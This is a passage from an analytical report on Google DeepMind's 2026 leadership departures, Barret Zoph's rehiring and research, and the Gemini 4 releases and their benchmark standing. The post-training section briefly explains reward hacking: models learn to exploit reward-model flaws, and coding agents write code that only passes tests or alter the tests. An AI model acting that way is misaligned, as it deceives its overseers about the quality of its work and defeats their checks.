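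A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to hurt the start-up's fundraising. Thinking Machines had been discussing a new round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and 机器之心 reports that those talks ended in January without a deal.

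At OpenAI, Zoph reported to Simo rather than to Mark Chen, the head of research, and became head of the enterprise business. According to Drecksler, he was selling Codex, the company's coding tool, to businesses. He left after five months, as Field reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. OpenAI confirmed his departure on 19 June, the day Jumper announced his move to Anthropic. Zoph's reason for leaving is not public.

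Google hired Zoph 23 months after he last ran post-training at a laboratory with a frontier model. Much of the progress in training agents to write software came in those months. But he spent some of that time selling a coding agent to companies, and probably learned what they liked and disliked about it. This could be useful to Google, which has no coding product that developers use as widely as its rivals' tools.

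### Neural architecture search

Zoph's best-known research at Google also used reinforcement learning, but to design neural networks rather than to train chatbots. In 2016 an engineer building an image-recognition network had to choose the number of layers, their sizes and how they were connected. Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* described a second network, the controller, that made those choices. It wrote out each design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. For each choice, it gave every option a probability and picked one at random according to those probabilities. The software trained the proposed network and based the controller's reward on that network's accuracy on pictures held back from training. It then adjusted the controller so that the choices in a better-than-usual design became more likely.

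The update follows a simple rule. If *θ* stands for the controller's parameters, *R* for the reward, *b* for the average of recent rewards and *P* for the probability that the controller gave to the design, then

*θ* (new) = *θ* (old) + step size × (*R* − *b*) × slope of log *P*.

Suppose recent designs have earned an average reward of 0.85 and a new one earns 0.90. The difference is +0.05, so the controller becomes slightly more likely to repeat each of the new design's choices. If the new design earns 0.80 instead, the difference is −0.05 and the controller becomes less likely to repeat them.

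The weakness of this rule is that it gives the whole design a single score. If a good network contains a bad layer, the controller still learns to favour that layer a little. Such errors average out only over many attempts, so the search had to try thousands of designs and ran on 800 graphics chips at once. The best network it found misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures, about as good as the best networks people had designed.

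In 2017 Zoph, Le and two colleagues reduced the computing needed for the search in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. The controller designed a small block instead of a whole network, and the researchers stacked copies of it. They searched with small images, then used the winning block in a larger network for a much harder set of images. The search took 500 chips four days, or 2,000 chip-days. The earlier method had taken 800 chips 28 days, or 22,400 chip-days, although those chips were slower.

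Neither paper gives Google an advantage today, since anyone can read them, and people, not a search, designed the Transformer that Gemini runs on. Le has also taken this line of research to Discovery Loop. Constantin reported that Le told Wired one result might be that "we will discover a different transformer architecture". Google rehired Zoph three weeks after losing Le, his co-author on the 2016 paper.

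The update rule is more relevant to Zoph's new job, because laboratories train language models with refined versions of it. The model replaces the controller, and its answer replaces the design. The model still gets a single score for everything it did, so if a coding agent takes 200 steps and its program fails the tests, the score doesn't show which step was wrong. Someone has to decide whether to reward partial progress, how many attempts to compare and which tasks are worth the computing power.

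### The Switch Transformer

Zoph later worked on mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles any given token. The 2017 version by Shazeer, Dean, Le and others sent each token to several experts, which are small networks inside the large one. Researchers thought a model had to compare at least two experts to learn which was better. *Switch Transformers* (2021), by William Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, sent each token to only one.

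A part of the network called the router gives each expert a probability and sends the token to the expert with the highest probability. The router then multiplies that expert's output by that probability, which lets training correct the router as well as the expert. Training can raise the probability if the output helped and lower it if it didn't.

The largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts in each of its expert layers. According to 机器之心, it used under 3 billion of those parameters, less than 0.2%, for each token.

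Using one expert saves computation and communication between chips, but it can go wrong if the router develops favourites. A few experts then get most of the tokens and the others learn almost nothing. The authors added a penalty to prevent this. If there are *N* experts, *f* is the share of tokens that an expert receives and *P* is the average probability that the router gives it, the penalty is proportional to

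*N* × the sum of (*f* × *P*) over all the experts.

With four experts and an even split, every *f* and *P* is ¼, so the result is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the result is 4 × 1 = 4. Training therefore pushes the router towards an even split. The penalty has to be small, or training would prioritise an even split over choosing the right expert.

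机器之心 mentions only Zoph's part in this work, but Fedus was the first author and Shazeer the senior one. Le was not an author, and Shazeer had no part in the two papers on architecture search. Zoph's return does not give Google back what Le or Shazeer had learned since those papers. Zoph left Google before the Gemini project began, so he has to learn how the current models work from the people who stayed.

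### The post-training of ChatGPT

机器之心 credits Zoph, Schulman and others with building the system for post-training ChatGPT. This is the experience closest to Zoph's new job, though he did not start the work. OpenAI published the basic method early in 2022, and Zoph arrived at most about four months before it released ChatGPT on 30 November. He probably had more influence on later versions.

OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT in much the same stages that Google uses for Gemini, starting with example conversations, then a reward model and reinforcement learning. It paid people to write the conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with help from a model's suggestions. For the reward model, it asked people to rank alternative versions of the chatbot's messages.

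A reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot under training can learn to exploit them, for example by giving long and confident answers that people tend to like. OpenAI's earlier published method therefore also charged the model for drifting too far from its starting point:

adjusted reward = reward − *β* × log(new probability ÷ old probability).

Here the probabilities are the ones the new and old models give to the same answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has a reward of 2.0, the new model is eight times as likely as the old one to give it, and *β* is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.2, which reduces the reward to about 1.8. If *β* is too low, the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, and if *β* is too high, the model hardly improves.

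Settings like this make post-training depend on experience. A rising score may mean that the chatbot has become more helpful or that its training has exploited a flaw in the reward model, and someone has to read the answers to tell which.

Coding needs a somewhat different method, because a program's tests can replace the reward model. Tests are also flawed, because an agent may write code that passes them and fails on everything else, or may change them. Each attempt can last for hours, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds. Zoph's work on ChatGPT therefore prepared him well to run a large post-training effort, but it is weaker evidence that he can fix Gemini's trouble with agentic coding.

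That trouble affects more than programmers. Nolan noted that products for ordinary office work now use the same technology as coding agents. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, organises files and drafts documents for people who do not write code.

Zoph arrived too late to change much in Gemini 3.5 Pro, which partners were testing in July. Gemini 4 was still in pre-training that month, so most of its post-training was probably still to come. But he cannot supply the data on programmers' requests that Google lacks, and any details he remembers of OpenAI's methods are presumably confidential.

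### Matching the hires to the vacancies

Google filled one vacancy the day it arose, when Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory from Hassabis. Josh Woodward's job also grew to include AI Studio, according to Google's list of executives. The technical vacancies are harder to match with replacements.

| Vacancy | Who took it on, as far as Google announced in August |
|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Kavukcuoglu |
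| Chief technology officer (Kavukcuoglu) | No successor in Pichai's memo |
| Chief scientist of Google DeepMind (Dean) | No successor in the memo; Hassabis has a similar title at Alphabet but a different job |
| Co-lead of Gemini, mainly on future chips (Dean) | No new co-lead in the memo |
| Co-lead of Gemini, mainly on agents (Vinyals) | No new co-lead in the memo; Zoph's remit covers part of the work |
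| Co-lead of Gemini, mainly on model design (Shazeer) | No new co-lead in the memo |
| Senior researchers on coding (Jumper and Adler) | No individual successors in the memo; Zoph's remit overlaps with their work |

Zoph comes closest to replacing Vinyals. Training agents depends heavily on reinforcement learning, which both men have worked on for years. But Vinyals shared responsibility for all of Gemini, including decisions about which improvements to combine in a large training run. Google gave Zoph one stage of the process and did not call him a co-lead.

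Zoph is a poor replacement for Shazeer. The Switch Transformer shows that he understands model design, but he did that work in 2021, and Google hired him for something else. His role also doesn't cover pre-training, where Google had lost Pritzel.

Dean's work on chips may be better covered than the table suggests, because Amin Vahdat, already a senior executive in the field, was Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure both before and after the reorganisation. The harder part of Dean's job to replace was telling chip designers what future models would need and telling researchers what future chips could do. Vahdat's title covers infrastructure, and Google did not announce who would represent the model researchers.

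Someone may be doing a job even if no announcement names them. Companies rarely announce who leads a technical team, and Hassabis mentioned "the leads" in his farewell note without naming them. Some of the jobs may have gone to deputies who had already been doing much of the work. Still, Cai reported that the lack of an immediate plan for the departed leaders' teams worried some of their staff.

Google may also have wanted fewer leaders. Two of Cai's sources said that areas such as coding had received less computing power because it was scarce and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Giving Kavukcuoglu the final say could settle such arguments faster than appointing three new co-leads. But he also runs the whole laboratory and oversees how Google puts AI into its products. He will have less time than Shazeer or Vinyals had to study why an experiment failed, and fewer people of equal standing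 to tell him that he is wrong.

Below this level, Google DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and engineers than it lost. The Zeki Data analysis that Nolan reported also found that over the previous year the laboratory had gained ground in robotics, AI that controls physical machines, and machine learning for science, but had lost ground in computer vision. Those gains help the laboratory as a whole, but a robotics specialist cannot easily take over the design of the next Gemini model.

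The people best placed to replace those who left were probably already at Google. 机器之心 lists Thang Luong and Yi Tay among the people who congratulated Zoph on X. Luong leads a Google DeepMind team on "superhuman reasoning", and Tay has published widely on large language models. With them there, Zoph is joining an experienced group instead of having to build one.

Zoph may also help Google recruit. Axios noted in June that one or two important hires can bring in others, and Metz and Schoenholz had moved to OpenAI with him in January. Neither Zoph nor Google named anyone else in their August announcements.

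The Next Web took the hire as evidence that Google could still win back former employees, which it thought had not been obvious two years earlier. Google had already brought Shazeer back in August 2024, two years before Zoph, but it had to make the expensive Character.AI deal to get him. Zoph's return is better evidence than Shazeer's if he came for an ordinary job offer, but neither side has disclosed his pay.

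It is uncertain whether Zoph will stay. He left Thinking Machines 11 months after it launched and less than 16 months after announcing his exit from OpenAI, so The Next Web's figure of roughly 18 months at the company is too long. His second job at OpenAI lasted five months. A new leader of post-training would spend part of a stay that short learning how Google's systems work, and Gemini 4 would need him for longer.

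## September to December 2026: models, further moves and results

On 30 September, five weeks after hiring Zoph, Google gave its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but never did.

### From Gemini 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4

By September, Google had little reason left to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. It had already discarded versions that improved too little on Flash, and Flash kept getting better. On the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, February's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, Gemini 3.8 Flash 41 and Gemini 4 Argon 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google may have reused some of the work on 3.5 Pro, such as its new coding data, in Gemini 4.

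Three more Gemini 4 models followed within seven weeks. Kavukcuoglu announced them himself on Google's blog.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon, for selected partners |
| 13 October | Argon, for everyone |
| 28 October | Carbon, a stronger model, for selected users |
| 10 November | Carbon, for everyone |
| 12 November | Hydrogen, a fast and cheap model for everyday tasks |
| 18 November | Neon, for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost |

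His 2026 posts include *Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

Google limited Argon and Carbon to selected users for 13 days each before releasing them to the public. Some of that delay was deliberate. Google promoted both models for their computer security skills, which can help attackers as well as defenders, and it put Argon through a voluntary US government process for checking models before release.

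Mills noted that OpenAI had just scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, so Argon's main competitor from OpenAI was still the older GPT-6 Astra. That made it easier for Google to catch up.

### Level with the leaders, then briefly ahead

Argon scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis again counted Google among the top three laboratories. In July, Google's best model had ranked behind models from at least five competitors.

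On the day Argon launched, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found it disappointing in internal testing. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that many employees were relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

The sceptics got some support four weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index. Tests with private questions or answers, which are much harder for a laboratory to train on, make up 60% of the new score. Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57, although the two had been level in September. Argon may have been better prepared for the public tests. But the revision also changed which skills the index covers, so Argon may instead have weaknesses that the old tests didn't measure.

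A day later Google introduced Carbon, which took first place with 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That is a very small lead. One of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 research tasks and counts for 15% of the total. Solving five more of them would have added about 1.07 points (5 ÷ 70 × 15) to Opus 5.5's score, enough to bring it level with Carbon.

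Carbon held the lead for 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The new model scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, after it had lost the lead.

| Model | Company | Index, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | $7.76 |
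| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | $7.68 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 generation also passed Carbon in November, when Artificial Analysis published an article titled *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. But Fable 5.2 costs more than three times as much per task as Carbon, and Google launched Carbon at half the standard price used in the table. Carbon was therefore a good option for customers who did not need the best model.

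The research group Epoch AI has a separate measure, which it describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It merges many tests into one scale by estimating a difficulty *D* for each test and an ability *C* for each model. The expected score on a test is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took different tests can still be compared this way.

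Argon scored 166 on 23 October, the closest Gemini had been to the lead since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a 3-point gap is two to three months of progress.

In November Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Argon was 8 points, or about seven months, behind. Carbon is clearly stronger than Argon, so Google's best model was presumably less than 8 points behind.

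### Better at coding, weaker at office work

Gemini improved most at the kind of work tested by Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out technical tasks by typing commands. Weakness in this area had held back 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis reported in September that Argon scored 57%, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

On a broader index of coding agents, Carbon scored 59 with Google's Antigravity tool, while Opus 5.5 scored 62 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis singled out the improvement because Google had a history of doing badly at coding. Google had almost closed the gap in test scores within about three months of the reorganisation, though these scores do not measure whether programmers switched to its tools.

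Carbon was less impressive at the kind of work people do in offices. On AA-Briefcase, a test of agents doing such work, it had a rating of 1609, against 1678 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 69-point gap gives the stronger side an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−69/400)) = 0.60.

Judges would therefore be expected to prefer Kimi's work about 60% of the time.

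SemiAnalysis was also cautious about Neon, which it tested on GDPx, its set of 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called Neon "an impressive improvement from Google but still overrated" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

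### Work that began before August

Lundy reported in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Gemini 4 was already in pre-training when Alphabet announced its second-quarter results in July. The team must have settled most of the network's design and much of the training data by then. Dean and Vinyals were still co-leads, and Shazeer had announced his move only in June. Argon's scores are therefore better evidence of how well the departed leaders did their jobs than of how well Google managed without them.

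Credit for the later stages is harder to assign. Argon appeared eight weeks after the reorganisation, and Google's staff had already been trying it for some weeks. Kavukcuoglu deserves some credit, but he had been running Gemini for more than a year, so Argon is not a test of his new powers. Zoph arrived too late to do much more than adjust a nearly finished model.

Carbon came out nine weeks after Google hired Zoph. It has the same standard prices and input limit as Argon, so Google may have made it by giving Argon's pre-trained model more post-training.

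One result seems to count against this. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Carbon got 58% of the questions right and Argon 48%, and models learn most of their facts in pre-training. But Carbon's hallucination rate was also higher, at 11% against 4%. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model does not get right, including those it declines to answer. For every 100 questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

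| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |

Carbon attempted about 13 more questions than Argon and got about ten more right. Post-training can change how often a model attempts an answer, so Carbon may have had little more knowledge than Argon. Both models still had far lower hallucination rates than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were both at 50%.

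If this is right, much of Carbon's nine-point gain over Argon came from the stage of training that Zoph works on. Most of the credit would still belong to the people already there, because nine weeks is very little time to learn a laboratory's systems, plan a large training run and finish it.

Hydrogen and Neon do not provide much separate evidence, because both probably owe a lot to the same pre-training, directly or through distillation.

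### Two papers in number theory

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is about number systems in which unique factorisation fails.

Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 splits into primes in only one way, as 2 × 3. If we add √−5 to the system, 6 also equals (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. The class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation. If the class group has only one element, factorisation is unique.

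In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group occurs. For example, they predicted that about 44% of the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. Computer calculations fit such predictions well, but proofs have been rare.

The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of the conjecture. A computer checked the main theorems.

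The result fits the strategy Kohli had described in the summer, which was to build scientific tools on top of Gemini. It also shows that the laboratory could still produce serious science after moving so many scientists to Gemini. But the agents relied on a model that Google had begun training before August, so the proof is weak evidence about the new leadership.

### Who moved next

David Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, was one of the first companies that autumn to gain people who had left Google. On 7 September it announced six new "cofounders", including veterans of Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The company, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

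Two of the six, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver and Vinyals on AlphaStar. They specialise in reinforcement learning, which Google had just hired Zoph to work on. But some of the six may have left Google well before August, so the announcement is not good evidence of a new wave of exits.

Discovery Loop was a more obvious place for Google's staff to go. It received thousands of applications within 24 hours of launching, and the founders held more than 400 interviews, mostly in a café, before they had an office. By 2 December the company had 43 people, including the four founders.

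Dean did not name the other 39 or give their previous employers in his December post. He described a mix of experienced and early-career people, including several medallists from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Three of the 43 hold the ACM Prize in Computing, including Dean and Ghemawat, who won it together.

Even if all 39 came from Google DeepMind, they would make up less than 1% of its staff by either published headcount. Fewer probably did, since many of the founders' old colleagues worked elsewhere in Google and some recruits were just starting their careers. A few experienced chip or training engineers could still matter a great deal.

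Vinyals has also joined a new venture capital fund set up by Yann LeCun, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, but Business Insider reported in August that it was in talks at around $10 billion. At that valuation, the whole seed round would buy at most about 12% of the company, so Alphabet's stake would be smaller.

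### The August predictions

The prediction that Gemini would fall behind after the departures has not come true so far. Gemini was already behind in August, but over the next three months it caught up, led one index for 12 days and then slipped back to near the front.

But it is too early to test the prediction fairly. The departures should do the most damage to a model whose design and pre-training began after the co-leads left. Google showed Gemini 4 about ten months after it released Gemini 3. If the next generation takes as long, it will arrive in the summer of 2027. Until then, much of the quality of a good Gemini model may come from the work of people who have since moved elsewhere.

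Carbon weakens one version of the argument, that Google could no longer turn a pre-trained model into a competitive product. The people who remained finished at least two strong models after August.

**More people would leave.** It is too early to judge this prediction. Losses to start-ups continued to make news, but it is unclear when people changed jobs. Zeki's figures stop in August, partway through a quarter, and do not cover the months after the reorganisation. Comparable figures for the last quarter of 2026 would show whether Google DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one it lost. They should also separate people who went to Discovery Loop from those who went to OpenAI or Anthropic, because Alphabet owns part of Discovery Loop.

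Former employees had blamed some of the exits on frustration that Gemini was behind, and its recovery with Carbon may have eased that frustration. The recovery would do less about the shortage of chips or the appeal of shares in private companies.

Putting one executive in charge was expected to speed up releases, and they did speed up, at least for large models. Google went more than seven months without a new model above the Flash class, then launched Argon and Carbon four weeks apart. It had never been slow to release small models, and had released three on a single day in July.

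Kavukcuoglu's promotion probably does not explain the change. Gemini 4 was already in development before he took over the laboratory, and it is normal for several releases to follow the end of a long training run. His new authority may have helped a little, for example by settling arguments over whether Carbon or another project should get the chips. A better test of his influence will be whether Google meets its announced date for the next flagship, after missing two dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.
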